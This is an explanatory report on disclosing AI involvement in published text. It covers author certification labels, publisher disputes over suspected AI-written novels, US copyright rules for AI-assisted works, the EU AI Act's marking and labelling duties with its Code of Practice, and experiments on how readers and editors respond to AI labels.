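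AI CERTs, a certification company, reports that 3,000 members certified 5,000 titles during the trial, before the Guild opened the scheme to all authors in March. The UK's Society of Authors launched a similar logo the same month. In November, the Writers' Union of Canada offered certification to its almost 3,000 members, according to Entangled Text's *Writers' Union of Canada opens Human Authored book labels* (2026). Austrian publishers rejected an AI-free sticker as unworkable and adopted a model contract that requires authors to disclose AI use.

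A certificate avoids the problem of mixed sentences by excluding books with more than a few of them, so the author of a heavily co-edited book can't use one to describe how it was written.

### Contracts and canceled books

Publishers' own rules vary. Bloomsbury (2025) does not accept AI-generated text, and its authors must tell their contact at the company about any use of AI beyond research and brainstorming. Penguin Random House requires "original" work in its contracts and has trained its editors to discuss AI with authors, according to Publishers Weekly's *While AI Discourse Rages, Publishing Has More Questions Than Answers* (2026). Hachette Book Group distinguishes "operational" from "creative" uses of AI in its *Author AI FAQ* (2025) and concedes that the line can be difficult to draw.

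Three disputes this year show what happens when a publisher or agent loses confidence in a book's history.

In March, Hachette canceled the US release of *Shy Girl*, a horror novel that Mia Ballard had originally self-published, and stopped selling it in the UK. A New York Times reporter had approached the company with evidence that the novel appeared to be AI-generated. Ballard denied using AI and said that a friend who edited the book had used it without her knowledge. If that is right, the book would be AI-assisted by Amazon's definition, and an author can answer honestly about AI use and still be wrong.

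In the summer, Jerry Falade lost a two-book deal worth more than $2 million with the Macmillan imprint Minotaur. Falade denies that AI wrote his novel. Plagiarism Today's *Author Loses $2 Million Book Deal Over AI Allegations* (2026) reports that his agents withdrew it because they could no longer "authenticate how the manuscript fully evolved". They did not need to identify any AI-written sentences. A record of the writing process might have settled whether AI wrote the novel.

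In October, the Quebec publisher Boréal cut ties with Thélyson Orélien over his debut novel. Boréal said metadata in some of the documents showed AI use during the writing, according to *Publisher cuts ties with Quebec author after finding evidence of AI use* (Glorieux-Stryckman, 2026). The German publisher Rowohlt then canceled its 2027 edition of the novel, citing undisclosed AI use.

Publishers may have commercial as well as moral reasons for this caution. They pay for exclusive rights, and if AI wrote much of a book, they may have little to own. Wall (2026) suggests in *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns* that doubts about copyright may explain the *Shy Girl* decision, and Film Stories' *The book deal* makes the same connection for Falade's novel.

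### What US copyright protects

Copyright exists without registration, but owners of US works generally need to register before they can sue someone for copying. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023) requires applicants to disclose AI-generated material and briefly explain what the human author contributed. They must also disclaim any AI material that is more than *de minimis* (trivial), which excludes it from the registration.

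Copyright registration is the strongest case for disclosing which passages AI wrote, because the answer has a direct legal effect. Anyone can reuse a paragraph that nobody owns. Marking an AI-written paragraph in a court filing or journal article might help readers, but it doesn't change who owns the paragraph.

The principle predates chatbots, and the guidance cites a case about a book whose words were supposedly "authored by non-human spiritual beings". A federal appeals court held that copyright could protect the book only if people had selected and arranged the revelations.

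In January 2025, the Copyright Office published a report on how this applies to AI. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025) summarizes the test: copyright protects AI output only where a human author "has determined sufficient expressive elements". For text, the report's main conclusions are:

- Using AI as an assistive tool does not cost an author protection for their own work.
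- If an author's own writing is still perceptible in what the AI system returns, copyright protects that writing but not what the system added.
- Copyright can protect an author's creative changes to AI text, and a creative selection or arrangement of it.
- Prompts alone do not give the user enough control over the output.

The Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* describes how the Office demonstrated the last point. An image made from a detailed prompt about a cat contained the requested elements, but the AI system determined the cat's breed, pose and expression and added an incongruous human hand. The Office also rejected the argument that revising a prompt many times changes this.

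In co-edited text, an author who asks a chatbot for 50 new versions of a paragraph, each time with instructions such as "make it sadder", may have worked hard and still own none of the wording, while an author who types two original sentences into the first version can own those sentences. Some legal scholars think this approach undervalues prompting, since copyright otherwise requires very little creativity.

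Copyright protects the first doctor's original writing wherever it is still perceptible through the chatbot's rewording, and it also protects the second doctor's creative changes to the chatbot's draft. Protection depends on whose expression is in the final text, which is harder to establish than who wrote first, the test under Amazon's rule.

The courts have settled only that a work whose sole author is an AI system cannot be copyrighted, because copyright requires a human author. A federal appeals court ruled this way in March 2025 against Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist who had named an AI system as the sole author of an image, and the Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal a year later. Jason Allen's case is closer to co-editing. He used at least 624 prompts to make a prize-winning image and then altered it himself. The Copyright Office refused registration because he would not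 disclaim the parts AI had generated, and he sued in 2024. Neither case involves prose that a person and a model rewrote in turn.

### The Shupe registration

Elisa Shupe, a US Army veteran, used ChatGPT to write *AI Machinations: Tangled Webs and Typed Words*, a novel based on her own life. The Copyright Office first rejected her application. She appealed in January 2024 and won registration that April, according to The Fashion Law's *A Running List of U.S. Copyright Decisions on AI Works*.

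The registration recognizes her as the author only of the "selection, coordination, and arrangement of text generated by artificial intelligence". According to a Wired report quoted by Digital Scholarship, nobody can copy the book without permission, but its sentences and paragraphs are not copyrighted, so someone could in theory rearrange them and publish a different book.

The best-known registration of an AI-written book treats all of the text as AI-generated, rather than dividing it into human and AI passages. Shupe's copyright covers only the choice and order of the passages, which highlighting the AI-written text could not show.

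Her protection is also thin. A rival who reprinted a whole chapter would probably infringe her copyright, while one who took a few scattered paragraphs probably would not. It is unclear how much rearranging would make a new book. Currier quotes Erica Van Loon, an intellectual property lawyer, as saying in the same report that the Office was "struggling with where to draw the line".

The 2025 report gives authors like Shupe a basis for claiming any creative rewording of the chatbot's sentences, as well as the arrangement, if they can show what they changed.

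### What can an author truthfully disclaim?

Applicants describe the AI material briefly on the registration form and don't have to give page numbers. The guidance lets those who are unsure how to fill in the form state in general terms that the work contains AI material. The table applies the guidance and the 2025 report to four kinds of book.

| How the book came about | What the author could claim | What the author would disclaim |
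|---|---|---|
| A person wrote it and AI corrected the spelling | All the text | Nothing |
| A person wrote ten chapters and AI wrote two | The ten chapters, and perhaps the arrangement of the whole | The two AI chapters |
| AI wrote passages, and a person chose and ordered them | The selection and arrangement | All the text |
| A person and AI repeatedly rewrote each other's sentences | The person's own writing, creative changes and arrangement | "Text generated by artificial intelligence" |

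In the second case, the disclaimer works like a span label and is just as clear. The last disclaimer is also truthful, but it doesn't identify which sentences anyone can reuse. Illusion of More's *USCO Issues 2nd Report on Artificial Intelligence* says that works combining human and AI expression pose the hardest copyright question about generative AI, and that courts can only weigh it case by case.

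Deciding what counts as trivial is also difficult. In the clinic sentence, the AI system's surviving contribution is "Patient visits to", which nobody would bother to disclaim. But if AI supplied 3 of every 16 words in an 80,000-word memoir, it supplied 15,000 words. That total would not be trivial even if each contribution was, and the guidance gives no word count above which the total matters.

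An author who disclaims every sentence that AI touched gives up protection for much of their own writing. But an author who claims everything risks losing the registration, since the Copyright Office can cancel it and a court can disregard it if the author knowingly gave false information that mattered. In *Unicolors v. H&M* (2022), the Supreme Court held that a registration can survive an honest error, whether the applicant didn't know the facts or misunderstood the law.

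With a vague disclaimer, the question of who wrote which words doesn't come up until someone copies the book. If a competitor reprints three pages of the memoir, the doctor will have to show that those pages contain protected human expression. The doctor could use earlier drafts and chat logs to do this, without labeling the other three hundred pages.

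## What does European Union law require for published text?

Article 50 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, imposes two duties on text. Companies that provide AI systems must mark the output so that software can identify it as AI-generated. Organizations and professionals who use those systems must tell readers when AI wrote or altered a text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest.

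Publishers don't have to tell readers that AI was used if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Whether readers see a label therefore depends mostly on this review and responsibility, and much less on how much of the text AI wrote.

### Marking and labeling

Under the Act, a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic is a "provider", and a professional user such as a newspaper is a "deployer". The table summarizes their duties for text, leaving out an exception for law enforcement.

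| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| What it must do | Mark output so that software can detect it | Tell readers that AI generated or manipulated the text |
| Which text | Output that AI generated, or changed beyond standard editing | Text published to inform the public on matters of public interest |
| Main exception | Standard editing and other changes that aren't substantial | Human review or editorial control, plus editorial responsibility |
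| Applies from | August 2, 2026, or December 2 for systems already on the market | August 2, 2026 |

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which it approved in July, give the details. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

Under the guidelines, "public interest" is broad. It covers an AI summary of a newspaper article about a town council decision, a lifestyle article that compares diets for a disease, and a listed company's reports to investors. It excludes fantasy novels and most product descriptions. Text counts as published only if it reaches a fairly large number of unrelated readers, so an internal memo needs no label.

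If a journalist uses a chatbot at work, the newspaper is the deployer. People who use AI for purely personal purposes have no duty to label. A publisher outside the EU must label its AI text if it foresees that the text will reach readers in the EU.

Publishers got no transition period. An article that AI wrote in July 2026 needs a label if a newspaper publishes it in August without review, but not if it came out in July. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

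### The categories that disappeared

The Act doesn't specify what a mark or label should look like, so the Commission had independent experts draft a Code of Practice. Companies can choose whether to sign it, but those that don't must show in some other way that they comply. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents EU member states, have formally assessed the Code as adequate for showing compliance.

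In December 2025, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, in *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, proposed two categories:

- **Fully AI-generated content** was "fully and autonomously generated by the AI system without human authored authentic content".
- **AI-assisted content** had "mixed human and AI involvement". Text belonged here if the AI system "substantially impacts the content of text publication".

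The examples of AI-assisted text included AI rewriting or summarizing what a person had written, adding passages to it, and changing how it described events or arguments.

Nearly all heavily co-edited text would have fallen into the AI-assisted category. It would have covered both a chatbot's draft that a person had thoroughly reworded, which Amazon classes as AI-generated, and a human article to which AI had added one important paragraph. Readers would therefore have learned little from the label about what AI had contributed.

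The drafters planned to provide that detail through an interactive icon, which readers could have clicked to learn "what exactly has been AI-generated or manipulated". The icon would have used information from the provider's marks. This plan was the closest the Code came to requiring span-level disclosure. For plain text, though, the main mark is a watermark, which usually can't show which sentences AI wrote.

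By March 2026, the categories had been "completely removed", according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026). The Commission described the new draft as simpler and more flexible, with a lower compliance burden, but gave no separate reason for dropping the categories.

In the introduction to *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) explain that they made any measure voluntary if it went beyond what the Act requires. The Act requires publishers to disclose that text "has been artificially generated or manipulated", but not to specify which. The drafters also postponed the interactive icon because not every publisher would have the technology for it, and proposed a task force to develop it.

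Outsiders disagreed about the change. Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, welcomes it because sorting content would have been "a significant ongoing classification burden". *What Counts as AI-Generated?*, a critical essay, argues that the Commission tried and failed to define the most important boundary in the rules, and warns that publishers were left to decide for themselves when a label was necessary.

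In its *Input to the Second Draft of the Code of Practice* (2026), the human rights organization WITNESS objected that the March draft still encouraged labels that distinguished generated from manipulated content, but no longer defined the difference. It called this "the worst of both worlds" because two platforms could label the same content differently. WITNESS urged the drafters either to define the categories properly or to use one neutral icon that led to more information.

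Both the burden and the difficulty of definition are plausible reasons for the removal. Sorting a co-edited article is a burden largely because nobody has a good definition to sort it by. But the removal changed less for text than the critics suggest, because the December draft also exempted reviewed text and would have required a label on unreviewed text in either category.

### What the final Code asks for

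The European Commission published the final *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) on June 10 (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). The code requires publishers who sign it to use an icon or label built around the letters "AI". They can put it above the text, near the headline or in a notice at the beginning, as long as readers can see it without clicking on anything.

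Under the Code, a publisher "may label only that part of the text" that AI generated or manipulated, where appropriate. This permits disclosure of specific passages but doesn't require it. The Code has no labelling rule for sentences that both people and AI have changed.

The Code also brings back the abandoned distinction as an option. It provides a free icon marked "AI" and "GENERATED" for fully AI-generated content, another marked "AI" and "MODIFIED" for partly modified content, and a basic "AI" icon. In user tests across several EU countries, people noticed and understood icons with a text label better than those without one. This supports putting a word on the icon, but the tests don't show that publishers would choose the same word for the same co-edited article. WITNESS's objection still applies because the Code has no detailed definitions to guide that choice.

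Providers can go further than the Code requires by having their detection tools show what proportion of a text the AI system generated or manipulated, and where it made changes. Bontcheva and colleagues suggest limiting such detail to some users because it could confuse the general public.

### The 200-token threshold

For plain text, the Code requires a watermark only for text longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. The March draft exempted "very short text" without giving a number. Freshfields, another law firm, notes that the final version added the threshold. Text in a file that can carry metadata, such as a PDF or Word document, generally needs signed metadata as well.

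Bontcheva and colleagues chose a threshold of 200 tokens because current methods can watermark text of that length "with at least a basic level of reliability". They expect the threshold to fall as methods improve. Until then, providers may restrict plain-text detection tools to verified experts, such as regulators, researchers and fact-checkers, because the results can be misleading.

Under this threshold, a writer could also assemble a long article by asking a chatbot for one short paragraph at a time, and the provider would not have to watermark any of it.

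The labelling rule for publishers has no such minimum length. The Commission says, for example, that an AI-generated storm warning on a weather service's social media profile needs a label unless someone has reviewed it. An unreviewed warning could easily be under 200 tokens, so the service would have to tell readers that AI generated it even though software might find no mark.

### Where standard editing ends

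Providers don't have to mark output when their system only performs standard editing, which means preparing existing content for publication without generating anything new. The European Commission gives examples of what does and doesn't count as standard editing.

| No mark required | Mark required |
|---|---|
| Correcting grammar and spelling | Summarizing a text |
| Minor polishing that keeps the substance, meaning, style and message | Paraphrasing or rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning |
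| Formatting | Other substantial alterations |
| Translating | |

Neither description of rewriting covers the case where a chatbot gives an article a livelier style without changing its meaning. That is more than minor polishing, but it doesn't change "style, structure and meaning". The guidelines' general definition treats material changes to "meaning, style or intent" as more than standard editing, which suggests that such a rewrite needs a mark.

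In the clinic example, changing "The clinic saw fewer patients" to "Patient visits to the clinic fell" is probably minor polishing, but similar changes to every sentence could alter the style of the whole article. The guidelines call for a case-by-case assessment and set no threshold for the percentage of words changed, so repeated light edits raise the same problem here as they do for journals.

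Translation is surprising to see in the left-hand column, since the AI system chooses every word of the new text. Providers can still mark translations despite the exemption, as Anthropic expects to do with Claude's. A positive watermark test therefore doesn't show that the law required a mark, or that the publisher should have added a label.

The guidelines also treat translation differently for publishers. They list an AI-supported translation of a human-written article as exempt from labeling once a person has reviewed it. That example would be unnecessary if translations never needed labels, so a newspaper that publishes an unreviewed AI translation probably has to label it.

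### What counts as review

A publisher must label AI text on a matter of public interest unless the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organization holds editorial responsibility for it.

Human review means that someone with relevant knowledge deliberately examines the substance of the text, including at least a check of the facts. Editorial control means that an editor or similar authority can approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, which also includes fact-checking. Under the guidelines, none of the following is enough:

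- a spelling or grammar check
- an editorial policy that nobody applied to the text
- automated review, including review by another AI system
- quick approval by an editor who didn't engage with the content.

The responsible person or organization must hold ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, including the review. Readers should be able to find that person's or organization's identity and contact details easily, for example in a website's legal information. Both a careful review and someone who accepts responsibility for the publication are necessary, so naming an editor doesn't make up for a missing review.

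The exception also ends if AI makes a substantive change after an editor has approved the text. The publisher must then treat the result as AI-generated or manipulated.

### One article, three stages

Suppose a local newspaper reports on the clinic and the closed bridge, a matter of public interest because it concerns health services. The reporter's draft is 400 words long and goes through three stages:

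1. An AI system corrects the spelling and grammar.
2. The AI system then rewrites and reorganizes the whole article. An editor confirms the figures with the clinic, checks that the bridge closure explains the fall in visits, and approves the article. The newspaper takes responsibility for it.
3. After approval, the web team asks the AI system for a 250-word version. It changes "dropped by a third" to "collapsed", and nobody checks the result.

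The table shows what the rules would require if the newspaper published the article at each stage, assuming that an editor also reviewed the article before publication at stage 1.

| Stage | Must the provider mark the output? | Must the newspaper label the article? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Grammar correction | No | No |
| 2. Full rewrite, then review | Yes | No |
| 3. Shortened after approval | Yes | Yes |

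AI contributes most to the wording at stage 2, when readers see no label. At stage 3, the newspaper needs a label because AI changed the meaning after the editor's check. A second review would presumably remove that need, since the guidelines exempt an AI summary that has been under an editor's control.

Approval also makes it easier to mark the changed passages. The newspaper can compare the published text with the version the editor approved and ignore the earlier rounds of human and AI editing. If AI had changed only one paragraph after approval, the newspaper could label just that paragraph. The label still couldn't show a deletion, such as a cut to the explanation about the bridge.

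### Is review a better test than the share of AI words?

For co-edited text, a rule based on review is much easier to apply than one based on whose words remain. An editor can know whether they checked the clinic's figures even if nobody can determine whether the phrase "the clinic" survived the AI rewrite. A review rule also encourages publishers to check the article, since doing so lets them avoid a label. Under a rule based on whose words remain, they could avoid one by swapping synonyms.

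The main objection is that readers then can't tell what part, if any, AI played in a reviewed article. A newspaper could have AI write every story, have editors check each one properly, and never mention AI.

The exception for reviewed text fits awkwardly with the label's purpose. According to the Code, labels should inform people about a text's artificial origin, not indicate whether it is trustworthy. But review can make a text more trustworthy without changing its origin. The exception fits better with the Act's wider aim of reducing misinformation, because a fact-check can remove false claims whoever wrote them. It is less helpful to a reader who only wants to know whether a person wrote the article.

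A label can also be ambiguous. A publisher that checks an AI article and labels it voluntarily may use the same icon as one that checks nothing. Readers might then distrust the publisher that labeled voluntarily, even though it reviewed the article properly.

A fact-checker with access to the right detector might find a strong watermark in an unlabeled news story. The watermark would suggest that AI was involved, but it wouldn't show a violation, because the newspaper may have reviewed the story. An authority would also need evidence about whether that review took place.

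The final Code requires very little evidence about individual articles. The December draft would have required publishers to record the date of each review and identify the approved version. Cooley reports that the March draft dropped both requirements. Under the final Code, publishers without existing editorial procedures must name who is responsible and describe how they organize reviews, but they don't have to document each review. Media companies can rely on their existing procedures.

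This makes it hard to enforce the ban on superficial checks. If someone complained about the clinic article, the newspaper could describe its usual process but not show that anyone had followed it. A short private record of who approved which version, and when, would help an authority check this. It would also show whether AI changed "dropped by a third" to "collapsed" before or after the editor approved the article.

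## How do readers and editors respond to AI labels?

AI labels are supposed to change what people do with a text. Editors might check an AI-written passage more carefully, and readers might be slower to believe it. Researchers have tested both ideas, but mostly by labeling whole texts, so their results are only indirect evidence of how people would respond to labeled passages.

### How much editors change

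For *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026) paid 297 people with a background in computer science, about 80% of them students, to revise three abstracts each. Some received published abstracts, and others received abstracts that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had written from extracts of the same papers. The researchers told about half of each group where the abstracts came from.

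Everyone earned $15, plus another $15 if at least two of three reviewers accepted one of their abstracts, chosen at random. The reviewers compared that abstract with the published one but did not know whether a person or an AI had written the draft.

| Draft | Average change, source hidden | Average change, source disclosed | Accepted, source hidden | Accepted, source disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
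| Human-written | 310 characters | 248 characters | 73.0% | 73.6% |
| AI-generated | 245 characters | 210 characters | 70.6% | 77.3% |

When participants did not know the source, they edited the AI abstracts less than the human ones, by about 63 characters (roughly ten words) in the researchers' main estimate. They also rated the AI abstracts as more readable. Participants with doctorates, however, edited the AI abstracts more than the human ones.

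The average change to AI abstracts was 210 characters when participants knew the source and 245 when they did not. This difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.18), so the label had no clear effect on the amount of editing, which should have increased if the label prompted deeper review. Hazra and colleagues write in their conclusion that AI abstracts received more extensive edits when participants knew the source, but by their own averages, those abstracts received less editing.

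Disclosure had a clearer effect on human-written abstracts, which people edited less once they knew a person had written them (*p* = 0.045). Even this result is shaky, because the test treated three abstracts edited by the same person as independent.

AI abstracts were accepted almost seven percentage points more often when participants knew the source, which is the most favorable result for labels. The difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.08), but participants may have made better edits without making more of them.

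### What kind of changes editors make

In *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the keystroke logs from 869 of the experiment's 891 editing sessions. They grouped the keystrokes into bursts (runs of edits in one place without a long pause) and sorted the bursts into expansion, pruning, substitution and restructuring. In the clinic sentence, replacing "fell" with "dropped" would be substitution, and rewriting the whole sentence to open with the bridge closure would be restructuring.

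When participants with a master's degree or higher, who account for 37% of the data, knew that AI had written an abstract, restructuring fell by 16 percentage points as a share of their editing bursts and substitution rose by 19. Learning that a person had written the abstract had the opposite effect, with restructuring up 11 points and substitution down 18. People with less education edited in much the same way whatever the source.

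An AI label may not prompt deeper review. The more educated editors responded to the label by swapping words and phrases and doing less work on the structure. Yet the AI abstracts were weaker than the human ones mainly in how well their sentences connected, and editing did not close that gap. Da Silva and colleagues attribute the shift to a stigma against AI text, but editors may have thought the structure was good enough.

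Shallower editing did not necessarily produce worse prose. On the researchers' measures of style, substitution improved weak passages more than restructuring did.

Neither analysis measured fact-checking. An editor could spend ten minutes confirming a figure and change nothing, and the log would show only a pause. Hazra and colleagues interviewed six participants, and one said they always double-check AI text because language models hallucinate. The participants were also editing abstracts of other people's papers, and authors might check abstracts of their own papers more carefully.

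### Trust in the person who discloses

Disclosing AI use can reduce trust in the person who discloses it. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) describes 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people, in which Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona found a drop in trust every time. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that he or she graded with AI. Trust fell by 18% among investors when a firm's ads disclosed AI use, and by 20% among clients of graphic designers.

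Trust still fell when people said they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed its output. It fell further when someone else exposed the AI use. An author who doesn't expect readers to find out therefore has a reason to stay silent, which may help explain the low disclosure rates in journals.

In a follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann (2026) asked people to judge a described situation and found that when someone disclosed AI use, their way of working seemed less normal. They also seemed less committed and less authentic, which lowered trust. This loss of trust may shrink as AI use becomes more ordinary, but in the 2025 experiments it also appeared among people who used AI often.

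These experiments measured trust in a person or company, which can fall while opinions of the text stay the same. In *The Effects of Perceived AI Use On Content Perceptions* (2024), participants read human-written news, travel advice, health information and jokes. The researchers presented each text as the work of a human, a human with AI assistance, or an AI. Participants felt more negative about the creator when they thought AI was involved, but did not judge the content differently.

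Other researchers have found that labels also affect how readers judge the content. Hazra and colleagues cite an experiment in which evaluators read excerpts from German theses and preferred those labeled as human-written, even when the labels were wrong. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026) describe an "AI penalty" for messages that AI wrote entirely and for those it only helped write. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that a representative sample of UK adults thought an article was less accurate when it had an AI label, but that the label had few wider effects.

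A label may not affect whether readers are persuaded. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-generated message about a policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student-athletes. The message was about equally persuasive whether the researchers attributed it to an AI model, attributed it to a human expert or gave no attribution. This may reassure writers who worry about disclosing AI use, but it also suggests that labels may not protect readers from AI propaganda.

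### One line or a paragraph?

*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) varied how detailed the label was and how much AI had contributed to the article. Its 40 participants, recruited around a research campus, each read 12 short news articles. ChatGPT had made small changes to some and largely written others.

All participants first read four articles without a label. For the other eight, half saw a one-line label, such as "This article was largely generated with the help of an AI tool". The rest saw a paragraph that also listed the AI's tasks, confirmed that a human had reviewed the article and gave an address for reporting errors.

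| Measure | No label | One line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the article, from 3 to 15 | 10.3 | 10.4 | 9.9 |
| Trust in lifestyle articles only | 9.9 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| Source checks per article | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Would subscribe to the outlet | 50% | 44% | 28% |

The one-line label did not measurably lower trust. The detailed label lowered trust in lifestyle articles but not political ones, and fewer people wanted to subscribe. Even so, 22 of the 34 people in the final analysis preferred the detailed label. Because the detailed label combined several kinds of information, the experiment can't show which kind put readers off.

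The extra source checks may not reflect the caution that labels are meant to encourage. Participants had to spend a token on each check and believed they had a limited number, so they may have saved tokens during the unlabeled articles, which always came first, and spent them later. In interviews, they mentioned interest in the topic more often than trust as a reason for checking.

The amount of AI involvement made little difference to trust scores. Fewer people wanted to subscribe when AI had largely written the articles than when it had lightly edited them. The shares were 38% and 50% under the one-line label, and 22% and 33% under the detailed one. The groups were so small that these gaps represent only a few people. The two kinds of article were also different texts, and the largely AI-written ones were harder to read.

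The researchers also tracked participants' eyes and report results for 30 of them in *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026). People with the one-line label spent 19% longer looking at the page than those with the detailed label, although they had less text to read. The gap was 26% for articles that AI had only lightly edited. The researchers suggest that a vague label makes readers search the article for signs of AI. Marking the AI-written passages might save readers that search, but the experiment did not test this.

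Readers can also overlook labels. The researchers excluded six of the original 40 participants who had missed or not read at least one label, even though participants were instructed to read the label first.

### When polish looks like generation

A reader who sees "AI-generated" may think AI was much more involved than it was. Altay and Gilardi tested this in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (2024), using two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. In the first, the label lowered ratings of AI-written headlines by 0.17 points on a six-point scale, about a third of the effect of labeling a headline "false". Ratings of human-written headlines fell by a similar amount when the researchers wrongly labeled them as AI-generated.

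In the second experiment, some participants also read a definition of "AI-generated".

| What participants learned that the label meant | Effect on ratings, compared with no label |
|---|---|
| No definition | −0.10 points |
| AI chose the topic and wrote the whole article | −0.08 points |
| AI wrote a first draft from a journalist's sources | No significant effect |
| AI improved the clarity and style of a journalist's article | No significant effect |

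People given no definition responded much like those who learned that AI had done everything. When the definition described a smaller role for AI, the penalty disappeared.

This seems to conflict with Schilke and Reimann's finding that trust fell even when people disclosed using AI only for proofreading. One explanation is that the experiments measured different things. A headline's accuracy doesn't depend on how hard the journalist worked, but trust in a colleague may depend partly on whether they seem to have done their own job.

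For co-edited documents, the risk is greatest under the any-touch rule, because it gives a lightly corrected paragraph the same mark as a generated one. Altay and Gilardi's results suggest that many readers would assume AI wrote both.

More detailed descriptions can also mislead. *More Human or More AI?* (Kusters, Prajod and colleagues, 2026) tested four descriptions of how journalists and AI had produced a news article on 32 people: a text label, two kinds of timeline and a menu-based chatbot. A timeline that showed a person and a robot taking turns made mostly human articles look more AI-written. Participants' odds of choosing a more AI-heavy description were 3.5 to 5 times as high as with the other formats. A timeline organized by task made mostly AI-written articles look somewhat more human than the text label or chatbot did.

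### What readers assume about unmarked text

Labeling some items can also change how people judge the unlabeled ones. When fact-checkers put warnings on only some false news stories, people may find the stories without warnings more believable, which researchers call the implied truth effect. In a review of earlier work, *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that this can happen even after researchers explain the labeling policy.

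AI labels can have a similar effect on images. *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, 2026) reports a German experiment with Instagram-style posts in which labels lowered the perceived authenticity of AI images by 0.27 standard deviations and raised that of unlabeled images by roughly 0.05. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* describes two experiments with 11,044 people in which labeling only some of the images also made the others seem more authentic. The labels lowered belief in posts even when the posts' claims were true.

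AI labels can affect whether people believe the claim beside an image, as well as where they think the image came from. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites a study in which AI labels made people more likely to believe false claims that appeared with human-made images.

The evidence for text is weaker. Altay and Gilardi found no significant change in ratings of unlabeled headlines when other headlines had AI labels. But those headlines were about separate stories, whereas the paragraphs of a report usually come from the same author. Readers who see that an author carefully marked three paragraphs as AI-written may reasonably conclude that a human wrote the other thirty, and may also assume, with less reason, that someone checked those thirty.

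Marking some passages may also make readers more suspicious of AI text. The same review describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues with human-written Airbnb profiles. Attributing a profile to AI lowered trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles. Readers of a document with some passages marked as AI-written likewise see a mix of human and AI text.

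### An experiment that would settle the matter

No published experiment appears to compare passage-level marks with a single disclosure statement for the same document. Siddiqui and colleagues came closest with DraftMarks, but both of their groups saw marks on the text. Disclosure statements in research papers have hardly been studied. Prajod (2026) asks in *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?* whether anyone has tested if these statements help reviewers or readers judge the work.

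A useful trial would start with reports that people and AI had edited over several rounds, with a complete log of each. Some would be lightly polished and others mostly AI-written. The researchers would plant factual errors of similar difficulty in human-drafted, AI-drafted and heavily mixed passages. They would then randomly assign professional editors to see the same reports with one of five kinds of disclosure:

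- no disclosure
- a single statement that the author used AI
- a role-based statement
- marked passages under the first-author rule
- marked passages under the any-touch rule.

The main result should be the share of all errors that editors find, because marks could just shift editors' attention from some passages to others. For example, a report might have four errors in marked passages and six elsewhere. Without marks, editors find half of each, or five in total. With marks, they find three of the four marked errors but only two of the other six. Detection in marked passages rises from 50% to 75%, but editors still find five errors in total.

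The researchers should also record how long editors spend on each passage and how often they question correct statements. Afterward, they could ask the editors who they thought had written and checked each passage. The answers would show whether editors thought AI had written passages it had only lightly polished, or assumed that someone had checked the unmarked text.

The trial would need far more people than most of the studies of label detail had. If each editor looked for one error, and disclosure raised the chance of finding it from 50% to 60%, the trial would need about 390 editors in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Planting several errors per report would reduce that number. With enough editors, the researchers could also explain the labelling rule to some of them, to test whether a definition helps as much in a long report as it did with headlines.

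## What is disclosure meant to achieve, and does marking passages help?

People ask for disclosure for at least six reasons: to find errors, assign responsibility, give credit, prevent readers from being deceived, measure AI use across a field, or see where an AI system influenced a decision. The person who needs the information could be an editor, a teacher, a judge or a regulator. All of them have to judge work they didn't do, but they don't all need the same information.

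### Finding errors

The strongest case for marking passages is that it could help reviewers find errors. They rarely have time to check everything, so they need to know which claims nobody has checked. Marks could direct them to the paragraphs that a model drafted and no person has verified.

Suppose a health authority writes a report on whether to close the clinic from the earlier examples. AI drafted 10 of its 40 paragraphs and a person wrote the other 30. One in five of the AI paragraphs contains an error, compared with one in twenty of the human ones, so the report has 3.5 errors on average (2 in the AI paragraphs and 1.5 in the rest). A reviewer has one hour, enough to check ten paragraphs at six minutes each.

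Without marks, the reviewer picks ten paragraphs at random and finds a quarter of the errors, or about 0.9 on average. With marks, the reviewer checks the ten AI paragraphs and finds 2, more than twice as many in the same hour.

This works only if the AI paragraphs are the less reliable ones, which depends on how carefully the author checked them.

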